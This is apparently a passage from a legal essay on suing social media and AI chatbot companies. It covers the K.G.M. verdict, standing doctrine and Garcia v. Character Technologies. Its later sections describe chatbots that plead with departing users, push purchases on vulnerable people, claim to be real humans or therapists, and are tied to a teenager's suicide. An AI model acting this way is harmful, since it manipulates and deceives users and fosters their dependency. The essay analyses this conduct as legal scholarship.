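
### Which experts jurors may hear

Jurors can weigh only the scientific evidence that the judge lets them hear. In California, a judge must exclude expert opinion that is speculative or does not follow from the material it relies on. But the state's supreme court held in 2012 that the judge may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies.

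Two later appeals show when courts will let an expert testify about what caused an illness. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that an expert may draw a conclusion nobody has published, and that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose because the research is unfinished. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), by contrast, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. He relied on one trial, admitted its result could have been chance, and ignored other studies that had found no link.

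The social media companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. They argued that the experts could not separate the effects of the apps' design from the effects of the posts and videos. The distinction mattered because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Kuhl replied that jurors often have to separate causes. An employee might say that being unlawfully fired left her too depressed to go out, while her employer blames her divorce, and the jury has to decide how much of the depression the firing caused. Kuhl also noted that many studies had found harm regardless of what the children were watching, which she thought tended to implicate the design. But a study that didn't record what children watched cannot rule out that some of the videos caused the harm.

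One of the disputed experts, Gary Goldfield, had reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that scientists use to judge whether a correlation is causal, such as how strong and consistent it is and whether the supposed cause came first. The companies objected that he had lumped together different apps and different illnesses. In 2023 a federal judge had faulted experts for something similar in lawsuits that blamed a painkiller for autism and attention deficit disorder. Kuhl found that case different because the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of mental harms. She let Goldfield testify about causation but not about what the companies knew or should have known.

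Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that Kuhl admitted ten of the eleven experts and barred them from discussing the companies' intentions. It also describes a later hearing where Ashley Simonsen, a lawyer for Meta, argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Kuhl wondered how to apply that to distress, asking "What's the dividing line here?" if one distressed person sees a doctor and another does not.

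### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian whom court documents call K.G.M., brought the first of these cases to reach a jury. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or eleven (reports differ). She sued their owners, Google and Meta, along with the companies behind TikTok and Snapchat. She blamed the companies for her anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with how one looks) and suicidal thoughts.

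Her lawyers argued that the companies had carelessly designed their apps to be addictive and had failed to warn anyone. They pointed to feeds that never end, videos that start automatically, and constant notifications. She won on negligence, although news reports often describe the result as a verdict about defective products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that her product liability claims never reached the jury, because the court decided that social media platforms are not products.

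The companies first asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when there is no real factual dispute for a jury to decide. Kuhl refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Kaley had testified that features such as endless scrolling and automatic play had fed her addiction and, in TikTok's case, disturbed her sleep. Dr Kara Bagot, an expert on general causation, had concluded that such features could cause harms like hers. Kuhl considered this evidence enough for a trial. TikTok's owner objected that Kaley was already ill when she started using its app, but Kuhl replied that the jury could decide whether the app had made her illness worse.

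The claim about warnings raised a separate causation problem, because a warning can't prevent harm if nobody reads it. The companies pointed out that the family had not read the terms of service. Kaley's expert replied that an effective warning would have to be large and prominent. Kaley's mother, who first heard about the dangers from a television programme, testified that if she had known earlier she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone".

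TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial, which lasted almost eight weeks. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), Kaley testified that she withdrew from friends and family and would run to the school bathroom to check how many people had liked her posts. She said that being away from social media felt worse than the bullying she experienced there.

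Her lawyers relied heavily on the companies' own documents. One Meta document stated that to succeed with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to a company memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The jury also saw YouTube's goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified for a day and denied that Meta designed its apps to maximise the time people spent on them.

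These documents could show what the companies wanted and knew, but not what had made Kaley ill, and the defence concentrated on the cause of her illness. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the companies described verbal and physical abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was three, and her fear that her sister would commit suicide. They said nobody had diagnosed her with an addiction and that social media had played little part in her treatment. Google added that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for only about a minute a day on average.

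On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. It found that they knew or should have known about the danger to children, failed to warn about it, and were a substantial factor in Kaley's harm. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Kuhl had told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos, and that nine of the twelve had to agree on each claim. Ten agreed on liability and nine on damages.

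| | Meta | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| All damages | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jury awarded the punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Two jurors said afterwards that they reached the total by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what Kaley had been through and what work she could now do. They also said that Zuckerberg's testimony "didn't sit well with us". This fits Abraham and White's suspicion that courts worry less about putting a dollar value on an injury when the defendant behaved badly.

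The verdict shows that a plaintiff with a troubled childhood and no diagnosis of addiction can persuade a jury. It is much weaker evidence that the apps harmed her. The jurors did not have to calculate a relative risk, and two of them disagreed with the others throughout.

### Appeals and later trials

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she found substantial evidence that the design had harmed Kaley and ruled that Section 230 did not protect a company's design choices. She also upheld the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). The companies had argued, among other things, that Kaley's own expert on specific causation had made a damaging concession about what could be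 determined.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, so a higher court could still reverse the result (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* accuses Kaley's lawyers of dodging both Section 230 and the First Amendment. It predicts that Kuhl's decision to allow a trial at all will be a central issue on appeal.

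Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. At the time of the verdict, the court expected to hold two more such trials in 2026. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports an April ruling that lets the companies show jurors sensitive evidence about other possible causes of a plaintiff's harm. Future plaintiffs can therefore expect the same scrutiny of their families and medical histories.

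Thousands more suits are pending in federal court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined to hear an early appeal by Meta. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the judges reasoned that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the suits can now proceed.

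### Claims by states and schools

State governments have obtained far more money than Kaley, partly because they do not have to prove what caused any one child's illness. The day before her verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer-protection law. It found that Meta had misled people about how safe its apps were and had failed to protect children from sexual predators. The state could prove this by comparing Meta's public statements with what Meta knew.

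A judge then considered whether Meta had also created a public nuisance, an old legal wrong that covers interference with the health or safety of the community. In August the judge ordered Meta to protect its youngest users and to pay $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. Together with the jury's $375 million, Meta owes New Mexico $942 million.

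Other states had sued Meta together in federal court, and their trial began on 18 August. Eight days later, 51 attorneys general from states and territories announced a proposed consent judgment, a settlement that a court turns into an enforceable order. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. New Mexico is not among the states it lists.

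The settlement would also change the apps for everyone under 18. Teenagers could use them for at most two hours a day, and not between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifted the limits. Meta would stop showing teenagers how many likes a post had, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor would check that Meta complied.

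A settlement proves nothing about causation, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) cites legal observers who say that Meta's settlement will not bind individual plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to prove what caused their own injuries.

School districts have tried to recover what they spend on students' mental health, but they have to prove a longer chain of causes, in which the design harmed the students and that harm then cost the school money. Kuhl rejected these claims in 2024, reasoning that a school district does not itself become addicted to social media and that the students' addiction does not physically injure it (Insurance Journal, 2024). In November 2026 a California appeals court agreed that four districts, from California, Florida, Washington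 and Rhode Island, could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

The judge in charge of similar claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has been more receptive. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, she called negligence "a flexible mechanism to redress evolving means for causing harm" and let most of the districts' negligence claims proceed, but not those for harm from unforeseeable intervening conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that she later cleared a rural Kentucky district's case for trial, and that more than 1,000 other districts have similar claims. The disagreement resembles the one about banks and data breaches, because the schools and the banks have both lost money but most people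 would call someone else the victim.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Someone who sues over an AI assistant may have much better records than Kaley did. The jurors in her case had to reconstruct 14 years of scrolling from her memory, her medical records and the companies' data. A chatbot's log can contain every message in full and the time it was sent. A jury could see whether the chatbot pleaded with the user to stay, how the user answered, and whether the user mentioned friends less often over the months.

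The chat log may help the company as much as the plaintiff. People tell chatbots about their divorces, debts and earlier breakdowns, all of which are other possible causes of the harm. If the plaintiff wrote about suicidal thoughts on the first evening she used the chatbot, the company will show that message to the jury. She or the company may also have deleted the log, and even a complete one doesn't record what else was happening in her life.

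A log also cannot show what would have happened if the software had been designed differently. An expert could test part of this if the company has kept the version she used, by feeding it the same conversation with one feature switched off and seeing how its replies change. The expert would still have to guess how she would have responded to those replies.

Plaintiffs can cite a few randomised experiments as evidence of general causation, but the effects may be too small for courts that require a doubled risk. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case of their dependency pattern for every 23 people, an increase of about 4.3 percentage points. That more than doubles the risk only if fewer than 4.3% of people develop the pattern with a colder chatbot. A plaintiff would probably do better in a state where the jury can consider such a study alongside her own testimony, as Kaley's jury did.

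If AI companies ran larger trials of their own, plaintiffs would demand the results, as they demanded Meta's internal research. A cautious company may therefore decide not to study the question unless the law requires testing.

A user's earlier illness makes specific causation harder to prove, and many people turn to a companion chatbot because they are already lonely or depressed. Kuhl's answer to TikTok helps them, since a company can be liable for making an existing illness worse. But the plaintiff then has to show how much worse the company made it, and can recover only for that part.

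Suicide raises a further difficulty, because courts have traditionally treated it as an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's negligence and the death. Under the usual rule, which a California court set out in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a merely negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped, but may be liable if its negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. A family would therefore have to prove the person's state of mind as well as the chatbot's influence, and the company could point to other explanations, as the judge did in *Vance v. Judas Priest*. The person's last conversations with the chatbot might be the best evidence of both, and might also show how much warning the company had.

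The product also keeps changing. Endless scrolling changed little for years, so researchers had time to study it. An AI company may replace its model several times in a year and adjust it in between. By the time a study of one version appears, the plaintiff may have used several others. The company can argue that the study is weak evidence about those versions, and the plaintiff will have to show that the feature she complains of was present throughout. Under *Garner*, an expert in California does not need a published study of the exact product, which helps her somewhat. She would still be better off challenging a simple practice that persists across versions, such as pleading with users who try to leave.

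### How jurors divide the blame

Even if a jury accepts that an AI system caused harm, it may blame the system, which cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases and divide the fault between the victim, the company that supplied the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

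About 36% of participants had blamed the AI system in at least one case. In one of the cases, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Three participants began with identical answers and then moved the system's 15% in different ways:

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
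| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the author had lost $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under the first revised answer and $30,000 under the last. In 73% of all the answers that had blamed the AI system, participants moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of those participants had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The figure was 27% by a stricter measure that accounts for this.

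Small shifts in blame can matter a great deal in states that give nothing to a victim who bears half or more of the fault, and even more in the few that give nothing to a victim with any fault. Nguyen and colleagues explained such rules to some participants and gave them a calculator that showed who would pay what. Only about 4% of these participants' answers then crossed the line that decided whether the victim or the company bore the loss, compared with 2% among people who had not heard about the rule. Jurors who blame a user are therefore unlikely to change their minds when they learn that she will get nothing.

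None of the four cases involved dependency or emotional harm. In the closest one, a man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system, despite its advice to see a doctor. Participants gave him 64% of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the case so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Participants also answered alone online, without hearing lawyers' arguments or deliberating with other jurors.

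The result is still a bad sign for the hypothetical subscriber whose chatbot pleads with her to stay. She is both the user and the victim, so any blame the jury shifts from the system to either one reduces her award. Kaley's jury divided all the responsibility between Meta and Google, but she had started using their apps as a small child. A jury would probably assign some responsibility to an adult who paid every month and kept coming back. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making every careless company or user liable for all of the victim's recoverable loss. This would help the author if the editor could not pay, but it would not help the subscriber, because she is the only person besides the company whom a jury could blame.

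## Can someone sue who has suffered no physical injury?

Kaley's jury heard about depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Most people who feel that a chatbot has manipulated them will have less to report, perhaps a subscription they regret or friends they no longer see. American courts have long been reluctant to compensate distress without a bodily injury. Federal courts also apply a rule that can stop people from suing even when a company has broken a statute that expressly lets them sue.

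### Why courts distrusted emotional harm

Abraham and White list the old objections to compensating distress on its own. People differ so much in what upsets them that judges doubted distress could be a definite wrong. Nobody could say how much money distress was worth. And since anyone can claim to be upset, judges expected invented and trivial claims to flood the courts.

Courts compensated people for the pain that came with a physical injury. In the early twentieth century, many also followed an "impact rule" as a crude check against faked claims. Under this rule, someone frightened in an accident could recover damages only if something had touched them, even harmlessly, so a pedestrian could not recover for her terror if a car missed her by an inch.

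Abraham and White think attitudes changed partly because mental health care became a profession. Specialists could diagnose genuine distress and distinguish it from pretence, and the cost of treatment gave courts a starting point for calculating damages. This only partly answered the old objections, because a diagnosis doesn't establish what made someone ill, and much of what people suffer after a humiliation or a betrayal is not an illness.

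### Extreme and outrageous conduct

Courts compensated some victims of emotional distress before the tort had a name. Carrie Nickerson, a Louisiana woman who had once been a patient in an asylum, believed that someone had buried gold near her home. Pranksters buried a pot of stones and earth for her to find, then let her open it in front of a crowd at a bank. In *Nickerson v. Hodges* (1920), Louisiana's highest court awarded her heirs $500. Prosser collected such decisions in a 1939 article and announced that they amounted to a new tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress.

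Under the definition that the American Law Institute published in 1965, a plaintiff must show that:

- the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous;
- the defendant meant to cause severe distress, or acted recklessly;
- the conduct caused the plaintiff emotional distress;
- the distress was severe.

The institute's comments set a very high standard. Hearing the facts should make an average person want to exclaim "Outrageous!", and the distress should be more than a reasonable person could be expected to endure. Insults and petty cruelty are not enough. Abraham and White think this strictness made the tort acceptable to judges, because few cases could meet the standard and juries could decide the doubtful ones, so judges did not have to write detailed rules.

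Most chatbot conduct would fall short. "Please don't leave, I need you!" may irritate people, but few would call it intolerable in a civilised society. The hypothetical subscriber would also struggle to prove intent or recklessness, because the company wanted her to keep paying and may not have foreseen any suffering. Her loneliness grew over eight months, and a judge might not consider it severe. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the distress claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by a mother after her son's suicide.

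Her best argument would rely on another of the institute's comments, under which conduct can become outrageous because the defendant knows the victim is unusually vulnerable. The trick on Nickerson was cruel largely because the pranksters knew her history. A company would be in a similar position if it trained its chatbot to recognise grieving users and press them harder, but not if the chatbot used the same plea on everyone.

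She could instead allege carelessness, as Kaley did, and would not have to prove outrageous conduct. But many states let people recover for carelessly caused distress only in limited situations, such as when they were in physical danger or saw a close relative injured.

### Spokeo and the need for a concrete injury

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by banning a practice and letting its victims sue for a fixed sum. In federal court, though, the victims would still need standing. The Constitution limits federal judges to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has interpreted this to mean that plaintiffs must have suffered an injury of their own.

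Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This federal statute requires companies that report on consumers to take reasonable steps to be accurate, and it lets people collect $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a loss. Spokeo's profile wrongly described Robins as a wealthy married father with a professional job. Citron and Solove explain in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that he thought employers would consider him overqualified or assume he would not relocate for work.

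In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff does not have an injury just because Congress has granted a right to sue. The injury must be "concrete", meaning it actually exists. A website that published the wrong postal code for someone might break the law without hurting anyone. But the Court added that an intangible harm can be concrete, and told judges to consider Congress's opinion and whether the harm has a "close relationship" to one that courts have traditionally recognised. It did not decide whether Robins had met this test, but a lower court later found that he had.

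### TransUnion and the letter in the drawer

The credit agency TransUnion sold businesses an alert that told them whether a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it instead. TransUnion had already lost a similar case, in which the jurors added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices, but it had changed little.

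Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert in their files. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class members could not sue in federal court. The other 1,853 could, because TransUnion had sent reports on them to other businesses during the seven months at issue, and Justice Kavanaugh compared that injury to defamation. TransUnion objected that it had called them only "potential" matches, which was literally true, but Kavanaugh replied that the new harm need not be identical to the old one.

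The plaintiffs had not proved that anyone outside TransUnion saw the alerts about the other 6,332 people. Kavanaugh compared those alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He also rejected the argument that these people could recover damages because they had faced a risk of harm. He reasoned that a woman who gets home safely after driving ahead of a reckless driver has also been at risk, but has no claim for damages. At the appeals court's rate, the 1,853 people who could still recover would receive about $9 million in total.

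Justice Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He argued that courts had traditionally required proof of damage only when someone sued over a duty owed to the whole community. For example, a landowner could sue a trespasser who had damaged nothing, and in 1790 the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed damages without showing a loss. In a separate dissent quoted by Bloomberg Law, Justice Kagan objected that the Court had never before barred a specific group of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue.

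Solove and Citron (2021) object in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the majority's test is itself vague, since nobody knows how closely a new harm must resemble a traditional one. They also point out that Kavanaugh's examples of traditional harms include intrusion and the disclosure of private facts, which most courts accepted only in the twentieth century. This suggests that a harm can become "traditional" within a few generations, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a right against manipulation. But if state judges have to recognise the harm first, Congress will find it difficult to act before they do.

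### What does manipulation resemble?

A chatbot user who lost money because of manipulation probably doesn't need a historical comparison, since the Court treats financial loss as concrete. The subscriber who spent $1,200 could satisfy this part of the test if she linked some of the spending to the pleas. The comparison matters more for people who used a free chatbot and lost only time, friends or peace of mind.

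Fraud is the closest match when the chatbot has misled someone. Kavanaugh's treatment of the word "potential" suggests that a misleading statement could be close enough to a false one. But a fraud victim must have relied on the statement, so someone who saw through it would resemble the people whose files TransUnion never sent out.

**Undue influence** is the legal doctrine that best describes emotional pressure, and courts have long recognised the harm. But its victims have signed or given away something, and a user who stayed up until two in the morning talking to a free chatbot has done neither, unless a judge accepts that giving up time is enough.

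A claim for **intrusion** may work for unsolicited messages. Citron and Solove describe two federal appeals court rulings on unwanted marketing texts. One court dismissed a single text as a momentary annoyance, while the other compared a buzzing phone to an intrusion on someone's peace and quiet. A companion app that sends "I miss you" to someone who has closed it looks like the second case. A plea in the middle of a conversation does not, because the user chose to open the app and talk to the chatbot.

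The Court also left open whether emotional harm could count as concrete by analogy to the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The analogy would help few chatbot users if judges required conduct as outrageous as the tort requires, but it could help many if the distress only had to be similar in kind.

Lower courts can be strict about such comparisons. *Mary Nabozny v. Optio Solutions LLC* describes a 2022 ruling about a debt collector that gave a debtor's details to a company that printed and posted its letters. A federal statute restricted such sharing, but the appeals court found that it caused no harm of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised. Undue influence seems the best comparison for pleas that lead to a purchase. A user who paid nothing and complains only of lost time would probably lose in federal court, even under a statute written to protect such users.

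### State courts may still hear the case

The constitutional limits on federal courts do not bind state courts, so state judges can usually hear a claim under a state statute, and often one under a federal statute, without asking whether the injury is concrete. Most torts still include harm as an element, so this helps plaintiffs mainly when a legislature has decided that a violation is enough to sue. Solove and Citron warn that federal ideas about standing tend to end up "leaching into judicial thinking" elsewhere.

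The rule can also work against companies. Defendants often prefer federal court and can move many large class actions there. But if a company then argues that the plaintiffs have no concrete injury, the judge may send the case back to the state court the company wanted to avoid.

### When should the law require harm?

Citron and Solove want judges to recognise more kinds of harm. They sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Manipulation is one of six autonomy harms, along with coercion, failure to inform, thwarted expectations, lack of control and chilling effects. They define it as "undue influence" over someone's behaviour or decisions.

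This classification gives judges a name for the injury but no way to identify it. Citron and Solove concede that the line between manipulation and persuasion is contestable, and that few privacy suits have concerned manipulation. Their best evidence that the law can treat manipulation as an injury comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency. The agency regards practices that stop consumers from "effectively making their own decisions" as a cause of substantial injury.

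*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) offers a narrower account, which divides most privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted feeling of being watched. Objective harm happens when someone uses information about a person against them, in a way that they did not expect or were forced to accept. Calo worries that if "privacy" covers every objectionable practice, courts will overlook the other values at stake, such as autonomy and equality.

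The two accounts differ on some chatbots. A chatbot that offers an expensive upgrade because the user has just mentioned crying uses her information against her, so it could cause a privacy harm on either account. A chatbot that begs every user to stay uses no personal information. Citron and Solove's definition of an autonomy harm could still cover it, but under Calo's approach, the chatbot's critics would have to defend autonomy directly. That seems more honest, but they could then no longer rely on torts that courts already accept.

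Citron and Solove also question whether plaintiffs should always have to prove harm. In their view, a court needs to measure harm when a lawsuit is meant to compensate someone. If the lawsuit is meant to deter companies from breaking the law, the court should ask what penalty would do that. They defend Melody Stoops, who bought 35 mobile phones to catch telemarketers making illegal calls. Under a federal statute, each call could bring her at least $500. A judge dismissed her case because she had wanted the calls. Citron and Solove reply that she was enforcing the law when the authorities had not.

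Requiring harm can also lead to strange arguments. In one case, iPhone users sued over apps that they said were collecting their data without permission. The court accepted that they had suffered harm partly because the transmissions drained their batteries.

Citron and Solove accept much of the objection that liability without loss mostly rewards lawyers. They write that many class actions amount to a "shake down", in which a company pays the lawyers to go away, and that even small sums can ruin a company that owes them to millions of people. But they consider the lawyers' profits a necessary side effect, because agencies can pursue only a fraction of violations. They suggest that a statute could let judges require proof of harm where a regulator has already dealt with the violation.

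### Illinois pays people without a loss

Illinois has tested this approach on a large scale. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. As under the Wiretap Act, plaintiffs don't have to prove how much their privacy was worth in dollars.

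The amusement park company Six Flags took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. His mother sued, and the company argued that he had suffered no injury. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue over a violation of their rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without proving any further harm. Citron and Solove note that the court saw private lawsuits as one way the legislature meant to enforce the act.

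A dispute over Google's photo service shows how much the choice of court can matter. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a claim that Google had scanned people's faces without consent, finding no concrete injury. The plaintiffs turned to the Illinois courts, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million. Facebook had settled a similar case for $650 million the year before. Facebook users received roughly $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million.

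The fixed sums soon exposed companies to enormous damages. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled four to three against the restaurant chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingers to use its computers. The court held that every scan without consent was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The majority noted that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the law.

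In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could previously have claimed $500,000 for negligent violations. The amendment reduced that to $1,000.

A law against chatbots that plead with departing users would raise the same problem. If the subscriber heard one plea a night for eight months, a penalty of $1,000 per plea would come to about $240,000, two hundred times what she spent. A single payment of $1,000 per user would be more proportionate, and a company with a million such users could still owe $1 billion. The Illinois act is also easier to apply than a general ban on manipulation would be, because a court can check whether a company obtained written consent.

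### Small losses and arbitration clauses

A lawyer is unlikely to sue an AI company for one client who lost $1,200. Class actions address this by combining many small claims, but a company can often prevent them through its terms of service. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class action waiver requires each customer to bring a claim individually. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers contained both, although new users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days.

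Courts usually enforce these clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in tax they were charged on a phone advertised as free. California's courts had refused to enforce many class action waivers in disputes over small sums, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. Two years later, the Court enforced a waiver against merchants who would each have needed expert evidence costing at least several hundred thousand dollars to recover at most about $38,500.

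Some lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. This can be expensive for companies, which often agree to pay most of the arbitrators' fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of over $9 million in fees. Companies have since rewritten their terms to make mass filings harder.

Arbitration clauses do not bind regulators or state attorneys general, and children can often escape contracts they accepted. For most adults, however, the clauses make a claim harder to bring. Arbitrators also usually decide in private, and their decisions set no precedent. If disputes over manipulative chatbots go to arbitration, judges may never see enough of them to develop a new tort. Congress could let people take those disputes to court despite having signed an arbitration clause, as it did in 2022 for people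 who allege sexual assault or harassment. After *Concepcion*, federal law would probably override a state law that did the same.

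## Is a chatbot's output a product or protected speech?

The lawsuits over AI assistants that have reached judges so far mostly concern suicides, killings and severe mental illness, so the plaintiffs can more easily show a serious injury. But companies argue that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment, which would also be an obstacle to a new right against manipulation. The plaintiffs argue that a chatbot is a product, and that its maker should pay for a dangerous design just as a carmaker would.

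### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. He mostly talked to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and one of them asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school's basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the chatbots blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the same character.

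Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the service, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On 20 May, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it go ahead (*Order*, 2025).

Conway first ruled that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. A chatbot is not a person, so it has no constitutional rights of its own, but the First Amendment also protects people who want to hear or read something. She compared the company to a beer seller in an earlier Supreme Court case. The Court had allowed the seller to challenge an Oklahoma law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

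This right would help the company only if the chatbots' replies were speech. The company pointed out that courts had protected video games and social media, but Conway said it never explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the AI system that writes a chatbot's replies.) In her view, speech has to express something.

Conway relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how platforms choose what their users see. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice. Barrett wondered whether this would still be true if the owners told an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like Barrett's second example, and wrote that she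 was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech at that stage. She did not rule that the output was unprotected, so she could still have decided for the company later.

The company also argued that it provided a service rather than a product. The distinction matters because Florida makes the seller of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. In 2002 a federal judge in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022 a Florida judge treated Lyft's app as a product, because the plaintiff claimed the app itself had distracted the driver who caused a crash.

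Garcia's complaint challenged both the characters' speech and the app's design. She objected to sexual conversations and to what the characters said about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters stutter and say "uhm" as people do. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in it, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app".

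She also let Garcia sue for negligence, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. A claim under Florida's consumer-protection law survived too, because many characters insisted that they were real people and Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the ones he talked to were real. Some characters posed as licensed therapists, but Garcia had not alleged that Sewell believed this.

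Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia was suing over her own distress, but the chatbots had talked to her son when she was not present. Conway also noted that outrageous conduct typically requires offensive physical contact, a requirement that would defeat almost any such claim against a chatbot company.

Google had employed the two founders while they developed an earlier chatbot model, and it later supplied their company with computing power. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much into such a system's words. Conway thought these allegations, if true, could make Google liable too. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider evidence at this stage about what Google had since done to reduce the risk.

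### A settlement and a bankruptcy

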